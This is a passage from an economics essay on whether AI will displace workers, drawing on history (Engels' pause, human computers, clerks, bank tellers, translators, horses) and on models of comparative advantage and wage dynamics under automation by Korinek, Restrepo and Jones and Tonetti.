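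The distribution of new work among workers changed around 1980. Before then, new job titles appeared across much the same range of occupations as existing jobs, including many middle-paid jobs in factories and offices. After 1980, new work for college graduates shifted towards the professions, while new work for people without a college education shifted mostly towards low-paid personal and health services. When a machinist lost his job in 2003, the economy was still producing new kinds of work, but much of what was open to him without a degree paid badly.

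Younger and more educated workers also do a disproportionate share of new work, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* They used individual census answers from 1940 and 1950 and confidential survey data from 2011 to 2023. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* (2026) suggests that these workers may find it easier to acquire the new expertise. New work pays more at first, but the premium shrinks as others learn the skill, as the engineers' premium did in the cobweb example. MIT Stone Center reports that the premium is four times as large for new work linked to technology as for other new work, and that it lasts longer.

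The evidence suggests that automation itself does not create new work. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched the work of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, as with a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails that matched the work of nail technicians.

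Autor and colleagues found that new job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, and that automation did not predict them. Augmentation increased employment in an occupation, and automation reduced it. To check that growing occupations were not just attracting inventors, they used only the variation in patents that followed from breakthroughs about twenty years earlier, and the results held. Automation's negative effect on jobs seems to have grown since 1980, while augmentation's positive effect has not, although they caution that their measures are too crude to settle this. This pattern fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding, which is based on quite different data.

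New kinds of work depend on demand as well as invention. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations that faced Chinese import competition, and faster in those where changes in the age of the population raised demand. Government can also create demand. According to the MIT Stone Center, building war plants in the 1940s seems to have helped local workers move into better-paid work that required more expertise.

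### How long British workers waited

Even if demand for labour recovers, pay may take much longer to rise. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that during the Industrial Revolution in Britain, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but average real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

On Allen's figures, average real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, which is most of a working life. He attributes this to the new technology needing a lot of capital, which was scarce. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. Owners invested part of their profits, and once there was enough capital to match the technology, wages grew in line with productivity.

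Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Using the same wage data but newer estimates of output, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by only about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real wages by about 12%. Wages then fell further behind, but most of the gap had closed by 1850.

Crafts also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate labour's share. Suppose a mill worker's wage stays the same while bread gets more expensive and cloth gets cheaper. The worker is poorer because the wage buys less bread. But the employer has to sell more cloth to pay that wage, so the worker gets a larger share of what the mill produces. When Crafts adjusts wages for the prices of what Britain produced, labour's share rises slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits still rose as a share of national income, while landowners' share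 fell.

Historians also disagree about how much wages rose. Crafts cites two other studies that put the rise in real wages from 1780 to 1840 at 35% and 46.5%, but he doubts that their data are better.

The Economist uses this work to argue that Engels' pause is a poor guide to what AI will do. It says wages grew at least as fast during the pause as in the half-century before, and attributes the high price of food to war and to tariffs on imported grain. Population growth probably also held down real wages. It roughly tripled after 1770, to 1.13% a year, and Crafts estimates that growth this fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, also find that sudden increases in population were largely responsible for slow wage growth.

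The Economist reports that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860. This is good evidence against mass unemployment, but we can infer little about pay from it.

The case against Engels' pause is fairly strong on labour's share of income but weaker on living standards, which rose slowly on most estimates. Even if workers kept their share, the Industrial Revolution is not a reassuring precedent for AI. Steam power spread slowly, and in 1830 all of Britain used only about as much horsepower as 1,000 modern cars produce. Productivity was growing by less than half a percent a year, so we can't tell from this period whether workers would keep their share if AI raised productivity much faster.

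The mid-twentieth-century United States is a better example of rapid change that went well. Output per head grew by 2.5% a year, and jobs at times shifted between industries and occupations more than twice as fast as they do today, yet wages rose. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks kept pace with automation during these years.

### Which of these sources can be relied on

Lower prices raise sales in almost any market, so they should do so under AI too. But sales aren't guaranteed to rise enough to increase employment. In Bessen's three industries, they rose enough to increase employment for decades, then stopped doing so.

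People who save money on one thing generally spend or invest it elsewhere, but that creates jobs only if people produce what the money buys. Services have needed many workers so far, but sufficiently capable AI could change that.

The creation of new tasks is the least certain of the three. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, *N* need not rise as fast as *I*. They also describe how the relative cost of labour and capital affects what kind of technology an industry develops, so cheap labour should encourage firms to find new uses for people. Some employers seem to have done this with the young women whom telephone companies no longer hired. But if this mechanism restores the balance, workers may have to accept lower pay first.

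Policy also affects the balance between displacement and reinstatement. In a 2026 paper summarised by Conversable Economist, Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson worry that firms will favour AI that replaces workers over AI that makes their skills more valuable. They note that the American tax code treats spending on machinery more favourably than on training. The close match between displacement and reinstatement from 1947 to 1987 may have depended on the technologies and policies of the time, and it did not last through the next thirty years.

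## Earlier automation of mental work

Cloth, steel and farming provide only indirect evidence about knowledge work, because the machines in those industries mostly replaced physical effort and manual skill. But since the 1940s, machines have also taken over a good deal of calculation, record-keeping and translation. The people who did that work were more like today's accountants and programmers than weavers or farmhands were.

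### Human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title. Observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed people, many of them women, to do long calculations. Someone with more mathematical training broke a problem into simple steps, and the computers worked through them with pencils, printed tables and desk calculators.

During the Second World War, nearly 200 women at the University of Pennsylvania calculated the paths of artillery shells for the US Army. Each path took a skilled person 20 hours or more. ENIAC, an electronic machine that the university built for the Army, could calculate one in about 30 seconds. The Army picked six of the women to program it. They had no programming manual and worked from the wiring diagrams, but they already knew how to split a shell's path into steps of arithmetic. At NASA's Langley laboratory, Dorothy Vaughan,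 who had run a segregated group of Black women who did calculations, later learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to colleagues.

Human computers who understood how a whole calculation fitted together needed few new skills to become programmers, while those who had only done the arithmetic needed more. These examples are weak evidence about what happened to most human computers, because they cover only six people out of 200 (3%) and people tend to remember the successful careers.

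Jobs in hand calculation never recovered. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that computing had become about 73 trillion times cheaper than manual calculation by 2006. People bought vastly more calculation, but this created no work for human computers because machines did every step. The new jobs were in writing programs and deciding what to calculate.

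### Clerks and the spreadsheet

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Before then, when one figure in a paper budget changed, a clerk had to rework every total that depended on it. A spreadsheet recalculates those totals immediately. Accounting software also took over much of the work of recording transactions and checking them against bank statements.

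In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson compared American accounting clerks, including bookkeepers, with inventory clerks, who keep track of goods in stockrooms and warehouses. Both groups did a lot of routine record-keeping and calculation that computers could take over, but the two groups fared differently.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
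| Accounting clerks: hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: jobs | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The number of accounting clerks fell by an average of about 1% a year. Retirements and ordinary departures could have accounted for a decline that slow, so the loss of half a million jobs may not have put many clerks out of work.

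A popular version of this story is that accountants and analysts gained what the clerks lost. Cheap calculation meant that a manager who used to pay for one forecast could ask for twenty, and someone had to choose the assumptions and explain the results. Current figures fit this story but can't confirm it, because they do not show how the number of accountants changed after the spreadsheet arrived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* gives 1.58 million accountants and auditors in 2024, with median pay of $81,680, and projects growth of 5% over ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* gives 1.53 million clerks in 2025, with median pay of $50,670, and projects a fall of 6%. (This series is separate from the one Autor and Thompson used, so it does not show a recovery since 2018.)

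Growth in accounting would have done little to help most clerks. Accountants typically need a bachelor's degree and clerks do not, so a 45-year-old clerk might have needed years of college to become an accountant.

### Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise

Autor and Thompson explain the clerks' divergence by which tasks computers automated. They define expertise as the ability to do a specific task that not everyone can do. In their model, a worker can do every task up to their level of expertise and none above it. Each occupation combines tasks of different levels, and its workers must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't.

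Suppose we rate tasks by the skill they require, from 0 (anyone can do them) to 10. An accounting clerk spends half the day adding and copying figures (level 3) and half working out why two sets of accounts disagree (level 7). An inventory clerk spends half the day counting boxes (level 0) and half calculating prices and updating records (level 3). Then a company introduces software that can do everything up to level 3.

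The accounting clerk now spends all day on level 7 work, which few people can do, and gets twice as much of it done, so pay rises. The inventory clerk spends all day counting boxes, which anyone can do, so many more people can take the job and pay falls. A measure of AI exposure, which counts how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, would give both jobs the same score.

In general, the theory predicts that automating a job's simpler tasks makes the remaining work more expert, so pay rises and fewer people qualify, while automating its expert tasks lowers pay and lets more people in. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes two more of Autor and Thompson's examples. Proofreaders used to check typeset pages against a manuscript. Digital proofs made this unnecessary, and proofreaders now do work closer to copy-editing. There are fewer of them, and they are better paid. After navigation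 apps reduced the expertise that taxi drivers needed, the number of drivers rose and their pay fell.

The theory explains the accounting clerks' higher pay better than their lost jobs. In the formal model, the hardest task that people still do determines who can enter an occupation. Accounting clerks had to manage level 7 work before the software arrived, so automating the level 3 work doesn't disqualify anyone. In practice, firms probably employed some clerks who did little except the simple work, and no longer needed them once the software could do it.

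Another explanation is that firms eventually stopped buying more bookkeeping because each needs only one set of accounts, much as households eventually had enough cloth. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this is plausible, but their model rules it out by assuming that demand for each occupation's output is elastic.

Easier entry is also unlikely to explain all of the growth in inventory jobs. If it were the only cause, employers would have had to hire about 7% more clerks for every 1% fall in pay, which is an extremely strong response. Demand for warehouse workers was probably growing for other reasons, including online shopping. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that Amazon, which pioneered inventory management systems, grew into the second-largest private employer in the United States.

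### How well the theory fits other occupations

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 American occupations. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new, using a language model to match tasks that had stayed the same but were worded differently. About 66% of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with 17% of the new ones.

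Autor and Thompson scored each task's expertise by the vocabulary used to describe it, on the theory that specialised work requires uncommon words specific to a field. This measure works badly for managers, whose tasks have vague descriptions such as "prepare plans". Still, occupations with higher scores generally paid more, even among occupations with similarly educated workers.

When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%. But among occupations with the same change in their number of tasks, a rise in the score of a tenth of a standard deviation per decade went with about 5% fewer jobs. Occupations that lost tasks also tended to lose jobs, whether or not those tasks required expertise.

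These results support the direction of change the theory predicts, but changes in expertise alone account for only about 2% of the variation in employment growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson also found that four occupations, including telephone operators, shrank dramatically. This is contrary to their model, which assumes that every job contains some simple work that machines can't do. The theory is therefore a poor way to forecast employment in any single occupation.

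Accounting clerks' average pay may also have risen partly because the least skilled clerks left. Autor and Thompson think both the mix of workers and the pay of those who stayed changed, but their data are too imprecise to separate the two effects.

### Typists and secretaries

For much of the twentieth century, large offices employed typists to type up dictation and handwritten drafts. Word processors made corrections easy, and personal computers then let managers and lawyers type their own letters. Few people now work as typists, although people type more than ever.

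Typing was a typist's expert task but is only a supporting task for a lawyer. The theory predicts that when a machine makes an expert task easy, more people enter the occupation at lower pay. Instead, people in other occupations took over the typing, and typists had no other tasks. Autor and Thompson classify every task in the typist's job in 1977 as routine, along with every task in only two other occupations, postal carriers and bank tellers. They had to leave all three out of part of their analysis because removing the routine tasks would leave no tasks to measure.

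Besides typing, secretaries arranged meetings, dealt with callers and knew how the office worked, so a secretary could keep the same job title while the work changed. Such changes seem to have been common. In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) found from American job advertisements published between 1960 and 2000 that changes in tasks within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine work as shifts in employment between occupations. However, advertisements describe vacancies, so they cannot show how many existing secretaries managed the change.

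A passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024) describes telephone operators, typists, bookkeepers and inventory clerks as "the information technology of their era". In the 1920s and 1930s, many young women who would otherwise have become operators took office typing jobs. Those jobs lasted about fifty years, long enough for most of the women to reach retirement, before computers automated typing as well.

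### Bank tellers

People who expect AI to leave jobs intact often cite bank tellers. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s. But the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan.

Bessen (2015) gives two reasons why teller employment did not fall as cash machines spread. First, the machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, and banks responded by increasing the number of urban branches by 43%. Second, tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial products, which made them more valuable to the bank.

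The new branches did not quite make up for the fall in tellers per branch. A city with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each has 2,000 tellers. With 143 branches and 13 tellers in each, it has 1,859, or 7% fewer. Something else must have kept the national total up. Cash machines were also only part of the reason for the new branches. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes Bessen as saying that banks wanted more branches partly because of deregulation.

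The number of American bank branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009 (Keil and Ongena, 2024, *The demise of branch banking*), and banks then closed them at an unprecedented rate. In Fortune (2026), the chief economist of Vanguard, an investment company, attributed this to mobile banking, which largely automated the trip to the branch, whereas cash machines had automated one task inside it. The share of customers who mainly used a branch fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. The Richmond Fed (2025) also links the closures to mobile and online banking, particularly at large banks.

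The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 tellers in 2025, more than 40% below the University of Michigan's figure for 2010, and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30%, presumably because it starts from a different count.

This decline need not involve mass dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 26,800 openings a year even as the occupation shrinks, all to replace tellers who leave. Some tellers are promoted to loan officer, and banks hired more loan officers as they expanded, but loan officers typically need a bachelor's degree, unlike tellers. The shift to customer relationships did not make tellers well paid. Their median pay in 2025 was $43,030, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

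In 2015, Bessen could reasonably treat bank tellers as a case of successful adjustment. Cash machines had left them real work, but that work depended on customers coming into the branch.

### Translators

Translation is a closer precedent for AI, because it requires advanced knowledge of language and machines have been getting better at it for twenty years. Google Translate launched in 2006, and a better method, neural machine translation, spread from about 2016. Michigan Public (June 2024) reported that the predicted mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened.

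Employment has since fallen, and pay growth has slowed. Slator, a language-industry publication, quotes an official estimate of 78,300 American interpreters and translators in 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 in 2025, a fall of nearly 6% in two years. Median pay rose from $57,090 in 2023 to $59,940 in 2024, but only to $60,170 in 2025, an increase well below inflation.

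The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports a larger decline over a longer period. Translators' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is now below the level for the whole economy. The official median, however, is 18% above the median for all workers. The two sources must measure pay differently, possibly because the official figure leaves out the self-employed, who made up almost a third of the occupation in 2023 and are probably the easiest translators for clients to drop.

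Machine translation probably caused part of this. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. In VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), they add that better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations. Translators who hoped to use those skills elsewhere would therefore have found demand falling there too.

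Translators still in the profession increasingly correct machine drafts instead of translating from scratch, which the industry calls post-editing. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Most reported a shift to post-editing, and many had lost work. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29% were considering it, 53% were not and the rest were undecided. Nearly four in five of those who reported their experience had been translating for more than ten years. Only 18% of members started the survey, and anyone who had already left the association could not take part, so these percentages are a rough guide.

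Autor and Thompson's theory only partly fits translation. If machines now do the expert part of the work, translators' pay should fall, and on the Financial Times' measure it has. But the number of translators should also rise because the remaining work is easier, and instead it is falling. As with typing, people in other jobs may be doing the simpler version of the task. A marketing assistant who speaks some French can now correct a machine translation without becoming a translator.

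### Applying the theory to software engineers

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson apply their theory to software engineers. Senior engineers design systems and solve difficult problems, but they also write standard code, look up syntax and fix routine bugs. If AI does the standard work, they can spend more time on design, so their pay should rise. For junior engineers, writing working code is the expert task. If AI does it, their pay should fall, but people who know what they want to build and have few technical skills should find it easier to enter the field.

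The prediction about junior jobs is the most worth checking. If AI mainly lowers the expertise the job requires, junior engineers' pay falls but their number rises. If AI mainly reduces the need for junior engineers, both fall. Firms might prefer the second outcome, since a senior engineer with AI can do the work that used to go to juniors. What happened in translation and typing suggests this is a serious possibility.

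The prediction for senior engineers depends on how capable AI becomes. Suppose design is a level 8 task. The theory predicts that senior pay rises as AI improves from level 3 to level 7 and takes over more of the supporting work, then falls to what people earn in jobs that need no expertise when AI reaches level 8. Rising pay therefore doesn't show that an occupation is safe. Coding agents can already do much more than the standard code and routine debugging in Autor and Thompson's example, so the theory's prediction for any given engineer may change within a few years.

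### What the machines left to people

In all these cases, the machine did a bounded part of a larger process, and people moved to the work around it, such as deciding what to calculate, explaining accounts, advising bank customers or correcting a translation. A technical reason for this with older software was that programmers had to specify every step in advance, which made it very hard to automate tasks that people do without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the problem as "we know more than we can tell". According to Autor and Thompson, AI has arguably overcome it by learning from examples.

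The good outcomes came about partly because some work remained for people to do. Where machines did everything, as in hand calculation, the occupation disappeared no matter how much demand grew. Unlike typists, accounting clerks and secretaries had other work to turn to.

But the work left after automation supported jobs only when employers wanted enough of it and still wanted the same occupation to do it. Translators still exercise judgement, but their occupation is shrinking. Tellers continued to handle customer relationships for decades, but then customers stopped using them. Demand for office work was also growing for much of this period, which would have helped displaced clerks regardless of which tasks the machines left them.

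The people who did well were often newcomers. An eighteen-year-old in 1985 could study accounting or programming, while a fifty-year-old bookkeeper might have had to hope that the simple part of the job lasted until retirement. This is consistent with older workers' slow response to information technology. In all of these cases, the machines could not learn the surrounding work, so the cases cannot show how much the outcomes depended on that limitation.

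## Whether AI could also take the new jobs

The main objection to premise 3 is that AI may also be able to do the new jobs that displaced workers would move to. A tractor could do a farmer's work but not the factory job the farmer moved to. But if AI can learn a new task about as soon as people can, employers can give the task to AI from the start, and reinstatement (new tasks restoring demand for labour) no longer occurs.

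In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) expect that an AI able to do all current remote work could probably also do new jobs as they appeared. They contrast this with what happened to human computers, the people once employed to do calculations. Calculators took over their arithmetic but were useless for whatever they retrained to do next, because calculators lack people's general cognitive skills. AI developers are trying to build those skills.

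Whether AI could also take the new jobs depends on how it learned the current ones. If it needed thousands of examples of people doing each job, people would have to do any new job for a while before AI could. An AI that can work from written instructions, as a new employee does, could do the new job without that delay. Mazeika and colleagues account for this difference by assuming that the AI has not overfitted, meaning that its ability is not limited to the particular jobs in a test.

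To measure how much remote work AI could do, researchers collected 240 freelance projects, such as architectural designs and computer games, which had taken people a median of 11.5 hours. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. In late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Much more capable models have since replaced all the agents in the test, so that figure is now only a historical baseline.

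The agents did at least as well as the freelancers on only a few projects, but these included work as varied as audio editing, image generation, report writing and data visualisation. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that AI is increasingly able to write code, and that specialised models can do parts of scientific research, such as working out the shapes of proteins. A programmer who moves into another occupation may find that AI is getting better at that work too.

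### Why horses had nowhere to go

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the comparison, horses were still indispensable to farming, transport and war in 1910. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak, and Leontief feared that machines would replace human workers in the same way. This seemed to be happening when American unemployment passed 10% in 1982. But unemployment then fell and has mostly stayed far below 10%, and most economists now dismiss the comparison.

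The earlier history of horses is more troubling, because horses did very well during nineteenth-century automation. According to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), America had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. In England, the railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone in 1900 could have argued from a long record that new machines always create new work for horses.

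When trains replaced coaches, horses could pull carts to the station instead. The internal combustion engine was different because it could do nearly everything that people used horses for, including that work. The decline in horses was slow enough to be misleading. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, but by 1960 American farms had only about 3 million horses and mules. The jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require a horse.

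*What About The Horses?* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. (Maxwell is not the Alex Tabarrok from earlier sections.) First, engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's advantage over people varies from task to task. Second, people can use new technology, which horses couldn't. Third, people own the AI, so they will spend the gains, partly on things that other people make.

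The first reason is weaker than it looks, because even if AI's advantage over people varies by task, they may not earn a living. In the horse essay's example, a tractor can plough five times as much as a horse or haul ten times as much. Letting the horse plough one acre frees the tractor to haul 10 ton-miles of goods, but if that haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer still gets rid of the horse. Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that something similar could happen to people, who might produce more but earn less because AI had made their products so cheap.

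The second reason holds as long as the new machines need people to run them. The third protects people as a group better than it protects individuals. A displaced accountant who owns no shares gets none of the profits from AI unless the owners buy something the accountant can produce or a government redistributes the money.

Albrecht adds that horses had basically one job, while people can change occupations. This is the most important difference, but it helps workers only if AI can't also do their next job.

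### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do the task than any other producer would, even if another producer is better at everything.

Suppose AI can produce 10 financial analyses or 5 care plans for elderly patients with an hour of computing, and a person can produce one of either in an hour. The AI is better at both. But each care plan the AI produces means two fewer analyses, while each one the person produces means only one fewer, so the person has a comparative advantage in care plans.

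The price of computing determines how much that advantage is worth.

| Price of an hour of computing | Cost of an AI analysis | Cost of an AI care plan | Most a person can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| $200 | $20 | $40 | $40 |

If clients think care plans written by a person and by AI are equally good, they won't pay the person more than the AI version costs. The person can find work at either price and earns twice as much from care plans as from analyses. But while $40 an hour is a good wage in most places, nobody can live on 40 cents an hour.

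Low wages would matter less for things that AI makes cheaper. In this example, an hour's pay always buys two analyses or one care plan, which is at least as much as the person could have produced alone. But workers would also need things that AI does not make cheaper. If rent stays at $1,000 a month, someone earning 40 cents an hour would have to work 2,500 hours a month to pay it, and a month has only about 730. Similarly, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

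The cap on wages is hard to predict because it depends on both the price of computing and how much AI can do with it. In an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. As models improve, people find more valuable uses for each hour of computing. A higher rent alone would raise the cap. But if the same improvement lets AI write 50 care plans an hour instead of 5, the rent has to rise tenfold to keep the cap where it was.

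### How wages could rise and then fall

The care-plan example takes the price of computing as given. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), model how wages change as machines take over more tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can eventually do every task that people do unless complexity has no upper limit, in which case some tasks always remain out of reach.

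Korinek summarises four of these scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Machines can do all human work within 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario and within 5 years in the aggressive one. Korinek took both timelines from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI, so they are assumptions of the model rather than predictions.

With a fixed number of workers and machines, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. To see why, suppose a product takes one unit of each of ten tasks, and a worker or a machine can do one unit a day. The 60 workers can do every task, but machines can do only the automated ones. Employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to daily output, measured in products.

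| Automated tasks | Daily wage with 40 machines | Daily wage with 90 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When machines can do two tasks, the 60 workers split up across the other eight and make 7.5 products a day. Workers are scarce and some machines stand idle, so workers get the whole output. As machines take over more tasks, workers concentrate on fewer and their pay rises. But when machines can do five tasks, 40 machines are too few to do all the work on them, so some workers have to do the same work as the machines. Each worker then adds no more than a machine does, and pay drops.

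With 90 machines, wages drop later. Korinek describes this as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and investment in machines, which raises them. Wages can fall if automation gets too far ahead of investment, even if some tasks are never automated. Once machines can do all ten tasks, adding more machines no longer raises wages, but it does reduce labour's share of income, from 40% with 90 machines to 1% with 5,940.

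Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies where such an economy ends up. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows. Producing energy is bottleneck work, while supplementary work might include hospitality, design and customer support.

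Restrepo shows that computers eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. If AI produced only analyses and people produced only care plans, more computing would increase the number of analyses but not the number of plans. If care plans were a bottleneck, they would become so valuable that some of the computing would be better used to write them. People could still write plans, but they would earn only what it would cost to have AI write the same ones.

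Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but it won't necessarily be well paid. In Restrepo's model, people keep such jobs because employing them costs less than the computing needed to replace them. If a receptionist cost more, the employer would switch to AI. A job that AI never takes over may therefore be a poor one to retrain for.

In Restrepo's scenario, wages stop keeping pace with the economy and the labour share falls towards zero. He illustrates this with estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10^54. But he puts the capacity of today's computers at about 10^21, equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On those figures, computing would have to grow enormously before the labour share collapsed, although AI may need far less computing than a brain does for many tasks.

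Total wages still end up at least as high as they were before AI. Restrepo argues that a representative group of workers could always set up a separate zone without AI and produce what they used to. If the rest of the economy paid them less than that, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its workers efficiently.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that this would help current workers, because today's economy is already partly automated. In the ten-task example with 90 machines, workers earn as much under full automation as they did with no automation, but only half as much as when machines did five tasks. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument can fail if production needs something else that is scarce, such as land, since workers in the AI-free zone would have to compete for it. He replies that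 wages and income from land, taken together, would still rise, but workers who rent would not receive the income from land.

How wages change on the way to this end point depends on whether computing power or AI's abilities limit automation. If computing is scarce, AI takes over each task gradually, as using it becomes worth the cost, and wages move smoothly. If computing is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, employers automate a task as soon as AI can do it. People with the last skills that AI lacks can then earn very high pay, which drops suddenly when AI acquires those skills. The high pay would attract students to work that AI might take over before they had paid for their training.

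Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow because computing may not keep getting cheaper. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. Slower chip progress alone would therefore not keep wages up for long.

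### How far weak links protect workers

AI may take a long time to learn some tasks even if it does most others extremely well. Jones and Tonetti argue that these tasks, which they call weak links, will hold back economic growth because they limit the output of a whole process however cheap or fast the other tasks become. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s. Their users are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

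Suppose that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that these tasks used to account for a share *s* of spending. Output then grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ again measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited free cognitive work would then raise GDP by only about 19% (their paper gives 18%). The result is very sensitive to σ. The gain is 50% if σ is 0.5, and GDP more than triples if σ is 0.75.

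AI could have a large effect on knowledge workers even if it raised GDP only slightly. In this calculation, GDP rises by less than a fifth even though AI does all the cognitive work in the economy. The calculation holds the output of all other work fixed, so it leaves out anything that displaced knowledge workers go on to produce.

Over the long run, the labour share depends on whether any weak links remain. If people always have to do a few per cent of tasks, more and more spending goes to those tasks, and the labour share rises towards 100%. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and caring for a patient with dementia. If machines eventually do everything, the labour share falls to zero. In an intermediate case, where the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it,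 the labour share settles at a little over 60%.

When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the general pattern of past automation, economic growth is almost identical in all three cases for about 75 years. We therefore could not tell from several decades of ordinary growth which case we were in. When they assume instead that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040.

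A weak point in their historical evidence is that they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They conclude that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower limit for the private business sector drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey argues more broadly that the model extrapolates from the last few decades and includes little that is specific to AI. It has no separate supply of digital workers, which companies could expand much faster than the human workforce. It also assumes that new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas companies have a strong incentive to work on the tasks that hold up the rest. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much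 easier than building a model that includes them.

This criticism limits what we can learn from the model about premise 3. Weak links keep people in demand only while AI can't do those tasks, and deciding what to calculate is also mental work that AI might learn. Fitting the model to past automation largely assumes that AI will take over tasks as earlier machines did, which is the point in dispute. The version based on the computer industry allows for faster progress, but it also relies on a technology that people had to program for each task.

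### Whether customers will keep paying for people

Customers may want a person to do some work no matter how well AI can do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends far. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if AI could give them the equivalent of a team of world experts at any hour. Where customers do insist on a person, the cap on wages no longer applies, because AI can't supply the same thing at any price.

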